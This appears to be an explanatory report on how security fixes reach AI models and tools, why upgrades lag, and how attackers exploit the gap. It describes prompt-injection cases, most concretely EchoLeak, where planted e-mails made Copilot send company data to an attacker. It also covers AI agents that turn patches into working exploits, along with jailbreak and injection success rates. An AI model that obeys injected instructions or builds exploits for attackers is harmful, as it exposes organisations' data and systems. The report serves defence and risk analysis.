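# Delayed upgrades to AI models and tools, and the security exposure they create

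## How AI models and tools receive security fixes

Like other software makers, companies that make AI models and AI software keep finding security weaknesses in their products after release, and they fix many of them. A fix protects customers only once their own applications run it. This sometimes happens immediately and without the customer's knowledge, but it can take many months if someone has to change a setting, install a program, test a new model or wait for another supplier to do one of these things. In the meantime, attackers can exploit a weakness that already has a fix.

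In January 2026 Google enabled a tool called Computer Use for preview versions of two models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The tool lets a model read what is on a screen and click and type on the user's behalf. This exposes the model to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page and the model treats it as an instruction. On 24 June, according to Google's changelog for its API (the interface through which customers' programs call the models), Google extended the tool to the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and added "advanced prompt injection detection". It announced no such detection for Gemini 3 Flash, which it continued to serve. A program that requested Gemini 3 Flash by name therefore kept the tool but, as far as Google's announcements show, did not get the protection until someone edited the program to request the newer model.

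A patch removes one specific weakness. An upgrade, such as going from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, moves the customer to a new version that may include the patch along with many other changes. Publicly known software vulnerabilities carry an identifier called a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"), so that vendors, customers and scanning tools can refer to the same flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of flaws that attackers have already used. The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can use a weakness against a given system. It opens before a fix exists, but customers can influence only the part between the fix's release and the day they adopt it.

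A fix can reach the customer in four ways. The provider may change a service that it runs, or it may release a new version of a model. The customer may have to install new software or new model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. If a vendor has built the faulty component into its own product, users must wait for the vendor to update that product.

### Changes on the provider's own servers

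Only the provider has to act when a weakness is in a service it operates. This applies to assistants sold as a service and to the filters that many providers use to screen a model's inputs and outputs.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a best-case example of a server-side fix. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant e-mails and files and passing them to a language model with the question. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* explains that an attacker could exploit this by sending several e-mails on subjects employees were likely to ask about, such as onboarding or human resources. Once Copilot retrieved one of these e-mails, the instructions in it could make Copilot send company data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. The security firm Aim Security found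 the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a critical severity score of 9.3 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it.

Microsoft published the identifier CVE-2025-32711 for a Copilot flaw on 11 June 2025, when the repair was already complete. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), said, "There is no action for users of this service to take." Microsoft tagged the flaw as one in an exclusively hosted service in the formal record, which is available in the vulnerability database GCVE. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on a later Copilot flaw, also lists customer action as "Not required".

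For EchoLeak, there was no delay between the fix and its adoption. The earlier part of the exposure window, from discovery to repair, lasted about four months, and customers could neither shorten it nor know that it was under way. The main drawback of this route is that customers depend on the provider's speed and cannot independently confirm that the repair works.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour after a customer has tested it. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 25 September 2026 the company corrected an error in image encoding that had degraded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna since their release three days earlier. The model names stayed the same, but a team that had approved an application using one of these models on 24 September was running something slightly different two days later. OpenAI advised customers who work with images to run their evaluations again. The correction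 addressed quality rather than security, but a security fix from the provider would arrive in the same way.

Server-side protections also do not always cover every customer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it introduced monitoring that checks an agent's work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI listed the monitoring among the changes to consider when migrating to the model, and said it applied to supported requests through the Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces. OpenAI did not promise the same monitoring to customers who stayed on an older model or the older interface.

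### New versions of a hosted model

When the improvement is in the model itself, the provider trains and releases a new version, and the model name in the customer's program determines how the customer receives it. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version, so customers who use one receive the new version automatically. A snapshot is a fixed version, usually with a date in its name, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. Configuring an application to call only one particular version is called pinning. To move from a snapshot to the new version, someone must notice the release, test the application against it and change the name.

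Google's alias gemini-flash-latest shows a benefit and a drawback of automatic delivery. Google switched the alias to the preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, so customers who used it were already on the newer model when the injection detection arrived in June. But Google did not offer Computer Use on Gemini 3.5 Flash until 24 June. Going by those dates, anyone who relied on that tool through the alias would have been without it for five weeks. In its model guide, Google promises to switch this kind of alias at every release and to e-mail two weeks' notice only when the change may stop existing programs from working.

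Providers steer production users away from aliases. Google recommends a specific stable model for most production applications. OpenAI repointed its alias chat-latest in June, August, October and November 2026, each time advising customers to use a numbered model family in production instead. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine poor practices in programs that call large language models, including failure to pin a model version. Its concern is reliability, including silent changes in a system's behaviour over time. The advice is sound on those grounds, but a pinned application also misses every improvement in the model's resistance to attack, and this deserves equal attention. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a model receives no more updates once the company labels it "legacy".

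A model's name can also mislead customers about which updates they will get. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-5 is a second name for the snapshot dated 1 November 2025 and retires with it, although the lack of a date makes it look like an alias. Google Cloud, Google's platform for business customers, uses the term "auto-updated alias" for names such as gemini-2.0-flash, which in the spring of 2026 pointed to gemini-2.0-flash-001. A customer who calls that name gets revisions of the 2.0 model but does not move to the 3.x generation.

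Some customers want to switch models but cannot. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* comes from the operator of a wellness application that must process its data in Canada. Google had given notice that it would retire the old model, but the recommended replacements appeared to be available only in the United States, in the European Union or through a global service. This is a single post, and Google may have answered it since, but any customer with a similar legal restriction could have the same problem.

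Pinning a model version also doesn't guarantee that an application will keep using it. Google released gemini-3.7-flash as a generally available model on 13 August 2026. By 8 October it had deprecated the model and was sending all requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash, with no earlier warning in the changelog. Google defines stable models as ones that "usually don't change", which leaves room for such a switch. On 18 September, Google told customers that it had not deprecated the older Gemini 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. But according to the copy of Google's announcements in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and redirected their traffic to newer models from 1 December. The replacements handle function calls (a model's requests that the application run a piece of code) differently and no longer accept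 some settings. Redirection ends everyone's use of an old version on a known date, but it also puts a new model into applications whose owners may never have tested it.

### Software and weights that the customer installs

Much of an AI system is ordinary software: serving programs such as vLLM, which load a model and answer requests; gateways such as LiteLLM, which pass requests to one or more providers; and agents that run on a developer's computer. Flaws in these programs receive CVEs and patches like flaws in any other software. Customers who self-host, meaning they run the system on machines they control, must learn of the patch, download it, test it and restart the service.

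Automatic updates help, but they have limits. In the summer of 2026, Google Cloud announced in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* that the command-line version of its security agent CodeMender would check for updates automatically, at most once every 24 hours and when running in an interactive terminal. Based on that description, a copy that runs unattended, such as in a nightly job on a build server, would not check. Users can also start the update manually.

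Some users deliberately stay on older versions. In the post *Antigravity deprecated one IDE version today and broke capacity routing for everything*, a user of Google's AI code editor Antigravity reports going back one version because a bug in the current release kept ending sessions. Google then withdrew support for the older version, and after the user was forced to upgrade, requests to one of the models failed immediately. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but the reasoning is familiar to system administrators, who may worry more about a known bug in the new version than about an unknown attack on the old one.

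Security weaknesses are harder to fix in models with open weights, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. Google could switch off Gemini 2.0 Flash for everyone on 1 June 2026 because the model ran only on machines that Google controlled. It cannot do the same with the Gemma 4 models, whose weights it released in April. If someone finds a serious weakness in them, Google can publish better weights and urge people to use them, but every copy already downloaded or passed on will keep working. These models have no retirement date, and each operator remains exposed to the weakness until it replaces the files.

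Many operators fine-tune the published weights before running them, which means training the finished model a little further on their own examples. The tuned copy starts from the base model's weights, so it normally inherits that model's weaknesses unless the new examples happen to counteract them. Releasing a better base model does not repair the tuned copy. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) observes that replacing the base model invalidates the tuned version built on it. The operator therefore has to repeat the tuning on the new base and test the result.

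Fine-tuned models hosted by the provider at least have an end date. Under OpenAI's policy, tuned versions shut down together with their base model. The company is also closing its self-serve tuning platform, and from 6 January 2027 the last remaining customers can no longer start new tuning jobs. Tuned GPT-4.1 models shut down on 14 January 2027.

### Components inside another vendor's product

Many organisations get their model or serving program as part of a product they buy. The vendor must first add a security fix to the product, and the customer must then upgrade to the new version. Either can be late. For example, the code editors Cursor and Windsurf came with an outdated copy of the Chromium browser engine, which users could not replace themselves.

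With models, the same arrangement requires different things of customers depending on the vendor. Retell AI (2026), which sells voice agents for telephone calls, told customers that it would automatically move them to replacement models on 25 May 2026. Customers did not have to do anything, but they could not choose the replacement. Retell AI moved users of Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Flash, whereas Google recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite when it shut down the old model a week later. An automatic migration can therefore leave customers one version behind the newest model.

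In *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), GitHub announced that it would remove both models from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 31 July. The removal required no action from anyone, but administrators of enterprise accounts might first have to permit the replacements in their settings. If an administrator overlooked this, developers would lose the old models and be unable to select the new ones.

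Make, a service companies use to automate office tasks, leaves users to replace retired models themselves. When Anthropic was about to retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users to find every module that called either model and choose another. Automations that hadn't been updated by that date would fail.

### Why a new model is not a patch

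A programmer repairs ordinary code by finding and changing the faulty lines. Other people can read the change, and the rest of the program stays the same. Customers can often install the patch without changing anything else, and the CVE entry lists which versions are affected and which are safe.

A model's tendency to obey an instruction hidden in an e-mail results from the combined effect of billions of numerical weights, so a developer cannot remove it by correcting a line of code. To reduce it, the developer trains the model further, which also changes other behaviour. A new version may resist more attacks than its predecessor without resisting all of them, so developers can seldom say that the weakness is gone.

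A weakness in a model's behaviour usually has no CVE. EchoLeak received one because Microsoft treated it as a flaw in a product and classified it as an injection flaw, a category that long predates language models. A model that is merely easier to manipulate than its successor does not receive one. Without a CVE, scanners have no entry to check for, the weakness cannot appear in the KEV catalogue, and a security team has no severity score to support an urgent change. The team has to infer the benefit of an upgrade from the developer's general statements and its own tests.

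Security improvements also arrive bundled with other changes. OpenAI's migration notes for GPT-6 Astra list the new monitoring alongside several changes unrelated to security: the model accepts no custom temperature (a setting that controls how much its answers vary), and it can call tools only through the Responses API. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API. When Google replaced its Antigravity agent in September 2026, it renamed most of the built-in tools, so customers who ran those tools on their own machines had to rewrite code. Google gave them 18 days before the old agent shut down. A customer who wants only the security improvement has to accept the other changes too, along with the risk of item-level regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The nearest thing to a patch for a hosted model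 is a filter that the provider places around it, because the provider can change the filter without changing the model's weights.

### Notice and retirement policies

Unlike ordinary software, hosted models limit how long a customer can put off an upgrade, because the provider eventually stops serving the old version. Retirement rules differ considerably between providers.

| Platform | Notice before retirement | Calls after retirement |
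|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models; previews may get only about 2 weeks | Fail on the standard API |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with an error |
| Google, Gemini API | At least 2 weeks for previews; an earliest possible shutdown date for stable models | Fail, or go to a newer model |
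| Google Cloud | Google sets the date after the next stable version appears and blocks new users a month before it | Typically fail with an error |

OpenAI reserves the right to shut down models with less than six months' notice where safety or compliance concerns require it, so it could withdraw a dangerous model early. It has also departed from its six-month notice rule without giving a reason. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. GPT-5 and o3 received the full six months.

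Anthropic used to promise at least six months' notice before retiring a model, according to an earlier, undated copy of its *Model Deprecations*, and it gave six months for Claude 2 in 2025. Recent notice periods have been close to the new minimum, at 62 days for Claude Sonnet 4 and 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic e-mails warnings to customers of its own API, and tells those who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages.

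Google's practice is the hardest to predict. It announced the shutdown of the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 26 February 2026 and shut it down 11 days later, on 9 March, although it promises two weeks' notice for previews in its guide. Calls to the old name kept working because Google redirected them to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's two platforms can also give different dates for the same model. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* reports a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model on Google Cloud, but no shutdown date on the Gemini API.

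Long notice gives customers time to test, and Kim found that more of them migrate before the deadline when they have that time. Long notice also keeps the old version in use for longer. Even with Anthropic's short notice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained in service for 14 months after the date in its name. OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have been in service for 29 months when it shuts down. Customers can stay on such versions until shutdown without breaking any rule.

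Providers retire models mainly for reasons other than security. Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones, because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with their number. Customers willing to pay may be able to keep a model longer. OpenAI invites developers who need a model after its shutdown date to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity.

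## How attackers use the time after a fix is published

A late upgrade does harm only if somebody attacks before it is installed. How much time attackers have depends on when six events happen: a developer introduces a flaw, somebody discovers it, the vendor fixes it, the vendor or the finder discloses it, an attacker first exploits it, and the customer adopts the fix. The order varies. Criminals sometimes discover a flaw themselves and exploit it before the vendor knows about it. In open-source projects, the fix is often public before anyone announces that it addresses a security flaw.

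Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a fix exists, and an N-day once the flaw and its fix are public but some users have not yet installed the fix.

William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh described a similar life cycle in "Windows of Vulnerability" (2000) and used incident reports to apply it to three flaws. Attackers were still breaking into systems long after fixes were available, and intrusions became widespread once somebody wrote a script that let unskilled people carry out the attack. Writing that script took expertise, which gave customers some time to upgrade.

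### What attackers learn from a fix

A security advisory usually names the product, the affected versions, the faulty component and the kind of mistake. Customers need this information to judge whether they are at risk, but it also saves an attacker from searching the whole program.

An attacker can locate a vulnerability by comparing the last vulnerable version of the software with the first repaired one, a technique called patch diffing. If the developers have added a check, the attacker knows where the old version lacks one and can work out what it would let through. When the source code is secret, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which used to require scarce specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days because the patch "provides a roadmap to the bug".

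Attackers can also study old patches to find new flaws. The researcher who found the Langflow flaw discussed below explains on HackerNoon that the search began with a hole the developers had closed a year earlier. The same mistake was in a neighbouring part of the program that nobody had checked.

Keeping quiet about a fix is a poor alternative to publishing it. Langflow's maintainers at first closed a researcher's report without publishing an advisory, and the researcher persuaded them to reopen it. Without an advisory, there would have been no CVE to alert users.

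Attackers can't compare versions of a hosted AI model's code or weights, but they may still learn something from release notes. For example, when Google announced injection detection only for Gemini 3.5 Flash, attackers could infer that Gemini 3 Flash might be the easier target.

### Langflow, hour by hour

Langflow is an open-source program, often self-hosted, for building AI agents and chatbots by dragging components around a screen. CVE-2026-33017, a flaw rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, let an outsider run code on a Langflow server without logging in.

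The researcher reported the flaw on 25 February 2026, and the maintainers merged a fix into the public code on 10 March. GitHub published the advisory in its database at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, according to the copy in GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026). Within hours, the security firm Sysdig set up decoy servers running vulnerable versions of Langflow. The times below come from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026).

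The first attempt reached a decoy at 16:04 on 18 March, 19 hours and 59 minutes after the advisory. Requests from a second address began a minute later, and by 16:39 attackers were steadily scanning several decoys. These early requests only tested whether the attack worked. Between hours 21 and 24, attackers with their own scripts looked through files, and one tried to install more software from a server prepared in advance. At 20:55, 24 hours and 50 minutes after the advisory, an attacker copied a decoy's environment variables, where a typical Langflow installation keeps database passwords and keys for AI and cloud services.

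All of this happened on decoys, so it doesn't show how many real organisations lost data. Sysdig saw six source addresses in 48 hours, but there may have been only two operators, because four of the addresses sent identical requests and the other two sent data to the same server.

The 20-hour figure could be too high or too low. Sysdig had no decoys in place for this flaw before the advisory, so it could have missed earlier attacks by someone who had noticed the public fix of 10 March. But the 20 hours are counted from 20:05 on 17 March, which is also when GitHub finished reviewing the advisory, and the researcher says the maintainers published it on 16 March. Attackers may therefore have had the text for considerably longer than 20 hours.

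It is also unclear how much work the attackers had to do. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time and concluded that the attackers had built their own from the advisory's description. But GCVE's copy of the advisory, last updated on 26 March, includes a working demonstration. If the demonstration was there from the start, the case is weak evidence of how fast attackers can develop an exploit, though it still shows how soon they will use one.

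### Which Langflow release fixed the flaw

Published sources differ on which version of Langflow was safe. The researcher listed versions up to 1.8.1 as affected, which implied that 1.8.2 was safe. Langflow's release notes, the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's public database indicated that 1.8.2 contained the fix. The maintainers' advisory listed 1.9.0 as the safe version.

On 26 March, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) of the security firm JFrog reported in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that the attack still succeeded when they tested it against both packaged forms of Langflow 1.8.2. The maintainers then confirmed that 1.9.0 was the corrected version, but it existed only as development builds at that point. One of those builds blocked the attack when JFrog tested it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) now also lists 1.9.0 as the corrected version. The change list for version 1.8.4, reproduced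 in NewReleases' *github langflow-ai/langflow 1.8.4*, mentions no security fix. Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on 13 April, 27 days after the advisory.

SC Media was therefore right to name 1.9.0 when it urged users to update at once, but 1.9.0 had no stable release until April. Users who had promptly updated to 1.8.2 had reason to believe, wrongly, that they were safe. Some records also remained out of date after the stable release. On 17 May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) still listed no available solution.

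The delay also affected organisations with a legal duty to act. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue in March and gave US federal civilian agencies until 8 April to deal with it. The deadline was five days before Langflow announced the stable fix. An agency could run a development build, stop using Langflow, or apply a compensating control, which reduces the danger of a weakness without removing it. Sysdig recommended blocking network access to the vulnerable function or turning off public workflows.

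In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) described another flaw in the same function that also let outsiders run code. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) lists 1.9.0 and 1.9.1 among the affected versions and 1.9.2 as the first safe version.

A stolen key keeps working after an upgrade until its owner cancels it, so Sysdig also advised anyone with a publicly reachable Langflow server to replace its keys and passwords.

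### How to calculate exposure

Suppose a vendor releases a fix on day 0, and let S(t) be the share of systems that still lack it t days later. A graph of S(t) is a survival curve, a tool that medical researchers use to follow patients after treatment. If attacks begin on day e, the average exposure per system, in days, is

E = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = e to infinity.

The integral adds up the number of unprotected systems on each day. If 98 of 100 systems lack the fix on one day and 96 on the next, those two days add 194 system-days of exposure, or an average of 1.94 days per system.

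In a hypothetical group of organisations, the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days after a fix is released, so the share still unpatched after t days is S(t) = 2^(−t/30). The mean delay is 30/ln 2, or about 43 days, which is longer than the 30-day half-life because some systems wait much longer than most. One day after release, about 98% of systems are still unpatched, so an attacker who is ready by then can reach almost as many targets as one who was ready at release.

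The table compares this group with one with a half-life of 7 days. When attacks begin before the fix is published, S(t) is 1 until day 0 because nobody can install the fix before then.

| Attacks begin | Average exposure, 30-day half-life | Average exposure, 7-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the fix | 50.3 days | 17.1 days |
| 1 day after the fix | 42.3 days | 9.1 days |
| 30 days after the fix | 21.6 days | 0.5 days |

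In the first row, seven days of exposure remain however quickly the customer upgrades. Faster upgrading can remove only the rest.

If a vendor releases a fix every 14 days and each fix takes 43 days on average to reach a system, a typical system lacks about three fixes at any time (43 ÷ 14). Installing one of them may still leave an attacker two other holes to use.

Survival curves also avoid a common error in measuring delays. Suppose a company has 100 vulnerable systems, patches 50 of them in an average of 10 days, and has not patched the others after 30 days. A report that averages only the patched systems gives a delay of 10 days and leaves out the half that are still vulnerable. The Kaplan-Meier method, the usual way to estimate a survival curve, includes the unpatched systems. Each time someone patches a system, the analyst calculates what share of the systems that were unpatched and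 under observation until then remain unpatched, and multiplies these shares together. A system that can no longer be observed, perhaps because its owner has switched it off, counts only up to that day.

The median can mislead too, because real curves often have a long tail. Suppose 90% of systems follow the 7-day half-life and the remaining 10% aren't upgraded for a year. The median delay is only about 8 days, but average exposure over that year is about 46 days, and the neglected 10% accounts for roughly four-fifths of it. This organisation would gain far more from finding the forgotten systems than from speeding up the rest.

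Exposure differs from the chance of a break-in because the formula counts every day after e equally, although attacks come in waves, and ignores whether an attacker can reach the system. For most flaws, no one ever detects an attack. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, found that attackers had used about 1% of the CVEs from 2025 by the end of that year.

S(t) falls to zero when a hosted AI model is retired. Choosing e is harder, because a weakness in a model's behaviour seldom has a disclosure date, and attackers may have been using it throughout the model's life.

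### How soon attacks begin

Three widely quoted reports from 2026 give very different figures for how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it or its fix is published. All three cover software in general, not AI models.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came before the patch on average (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reported the median time a flaw took to enter CISA's KEV catalogue, and its *Speed is no longer the advantage* (2026) gives the mean.

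| Source | Measured from | Measured to | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | Exploitation | Mean −7 days (2025) | −1 day (2024); 63 days (2018) |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Entry in CISA's KEV catalogue | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 (2025) | Median 8.5 days, mean 61 (2024) |

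The trend is the same in all three, but the levels are not comparable. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is much longer than CISA's and includes many in plug-ins for website software. Of 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoys in the first half of 2026, CISA had listed only 12. The CVE date is also an imperfect starting point. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex than that one date suggests (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). Sysdig cites a project called Zero Day Clock, which put the median at only hours by 2024. That figure is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's 80 days and probably reflects a different choice of flaws and dates.

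The mean time from patch to first attack can be negative even when most first attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth 100 days before its patch, the mean would be about minus seven days, although nine of the ten attacks followed a fix. In VulnCheck's data, 23.4% of the 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 had it on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.9% in 2025. For the rest, the first known attack came later, so a prompt upgrade could have helped wherever a working fix existed.

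The most damaging flaws may be more likely than average to be exploited before a fix is available, in which case faster upgrading would not protect the first victims. The three flaws Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, and VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were discovered through zero-day exploitation.

However, attackers can still exploit zero-days after a patch is released. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before Microsoft released patches in late July 2025, and three more did afterwards. One group used the SharePoint flaws to install ransomware. Customers who upgraded immediately had still been at risk from the first two groups, but they were protected from the other three, provided nobody had already broken in.

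AI software now appears regularly in these statistics. VulnCheck identified 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6% of its total, and saw attackers use 10 of them against its decoys. Two were further flaws in Langflow, which attackers used to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. Neither was in CISA's catalogue, so a security team that patched only what CISA lists would have missed both.

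### How AI shortens the time

Until recently, writing the exploit was a slow step. A 2020 Mandiant analysis, which Anthropic cites, found that 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much language models shorten this step. They gave models recent security patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, choosing flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

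Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches without human help. It also worked on 21 Windows patches without access to their source code, and produced its first demonstration of a kernel flaw within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). SecurityWeek counts 16 working exploits across the two products, all built within hours. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to reach 90% of registered devices, and the model finished its eight Windows exploits before the first device would have installed the patch automatically.

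Anthropic's publicly available models also produced working exploits, though fewer, when the researchers switched off the models' safeguards. The study covers only one part of an attack. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

The cost of developing exploits is also falling. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes how Mythos Preview turned a known Linux flaw into a full exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. *FORGE* (2026) cites a system called CVE-GENIE that reproduced 51% of 841 known flaws at $2.77 each. Reproducing a flaw in a test environment is easier than attacking a defended system, but at that price an attacker can try to reproduce the flaws in every new advisory.

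AI agents can sometimes find a flaw before its patch is public. A programmer quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, and found that AI agents could locate it. Open-source projects often share news of a flaw privately while they prepare a fix. If a rumour is enough for an agent to find the flaw, that practice becomes riskier, and some attacks that would have followed the fix will come before it.

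Up to the middle of 2026, there was little sign of a surge in real attacks. In the first half of the year, about 200 CVEs were known to have been exploited within 31 days of publication. Garrity found this was in line with 2024 and 2025, even though the number of CVEs had grown sharply. Garrity called the danger from AI overhyped, partly because attackers had exploited only 1.3% of the flaws that AI tools discovered. But that figure doesn't measure how quickly AI can write an exploit for a flaw that somebody else has disclosed. VulnCheck's own median also fell by a third over the same period.

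Evidence from later in the year is harder to dismiss. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes an attack investigated by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program, four days after two flaws in it were disclosed. The agents built a test system, wrote the exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so access controls on the leading commercial models would not have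 prevented the attack.

In November, Google and Mandiant reported an AI framework that turned security patches into exploits and launched them with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*; Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

The earlier table suggests that the fast group loses most, proportionally, from this change. If attacks begin one day after a fix instead of 30, the fast group's average exposure rises about eighteenfold, from half a day to nine days, while the slow group's roughly doubles, from 21.6 to 42.3 days. Organisations that patched within a week or two used to finish before most attackers were ready, and they can no longer count on that. Shortening the delay further, from one day to one hour, would add less than a day of exposure for either group, because nearly all of their systems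 are still unpatched at both points.

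## Whether a newer model version is more secure than the one it replaces

Counting days of exposure makes sense only if the new version removes the weakness. An ordinary patch usually does, though Langflow 1.8.2 did not. A new model version may reduce a weakness, leave it unchanged or make it worse, so a customer who delays an upgrade may give up a lot of protection, a little or none.

Security also covers several abilities that need not improve together. A model should refuse harmful requests from its own user, including jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around that refusal. It should also resist prompt injection by outsiders, and any code it writes should be free of vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is a bigger concern than jailbreaks for most companies, because their employees have little reason to trick an office assistant but anyone can send them an e-mail. Jailbreaks matter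 more for a chatbot open to the public.

### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually express a model's resistance as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial attempts that make the model do what it should refuse:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts × 100%

The result depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. When the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for prompt injection, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten tries the rate was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. These later rates could not have been calculated from the first. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. Some targets evidently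 resist however often the attacker tries, and testing is the only way to find out how many.

A model's security also depends on the setting in which it is used. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

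An attack's measured success rate also depends on what testers count as a success. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked Google's Gemma models and found a rate of 33.9% for Gemma 4 when counting every answer that was not a refusal. The rate was 12.3% when the answer also had to be harmful. Testers often leave this decision to other AI models, and those models disagree. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five leading models judge the same 6,840 answers. One classified 20% as harmful and another 66.5%.

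An attack success rate (ASR) can also mislead if it has no baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests, first asked plainly and then as jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the rate without jailbreaks was already more than half the rate with them. Maple and colleagues also warn that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", which is a reason to check how often a high-scoring model refuses. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that ASR doesn't show whether an attack works reliably when repeated.

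Because of these differences, customers can't reliably compare versions using figures from successive developer documents. Figures for two versions are comparable only if the tests used the same scenarios and equally strong attacks. For example, Gray Swan's figure was 33.6% after ten tries for Opus 4.5 and 5.5% after 15 for the later Opus 4.8, which looks like a large improvement. In coding environments, however, Opus 4.6 scored 0%, while VentureBeat reports 7.03% on single tries for Opus 4.8, which looks like a serious decline.

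### Prompt injection in successive versions

The best evidence for upgrading comes from Gray Swan's tests of several Claude models on one benchmark. After 15 tries, attackers had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases, Fable 5 in 2.8% and Opus 5 in 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

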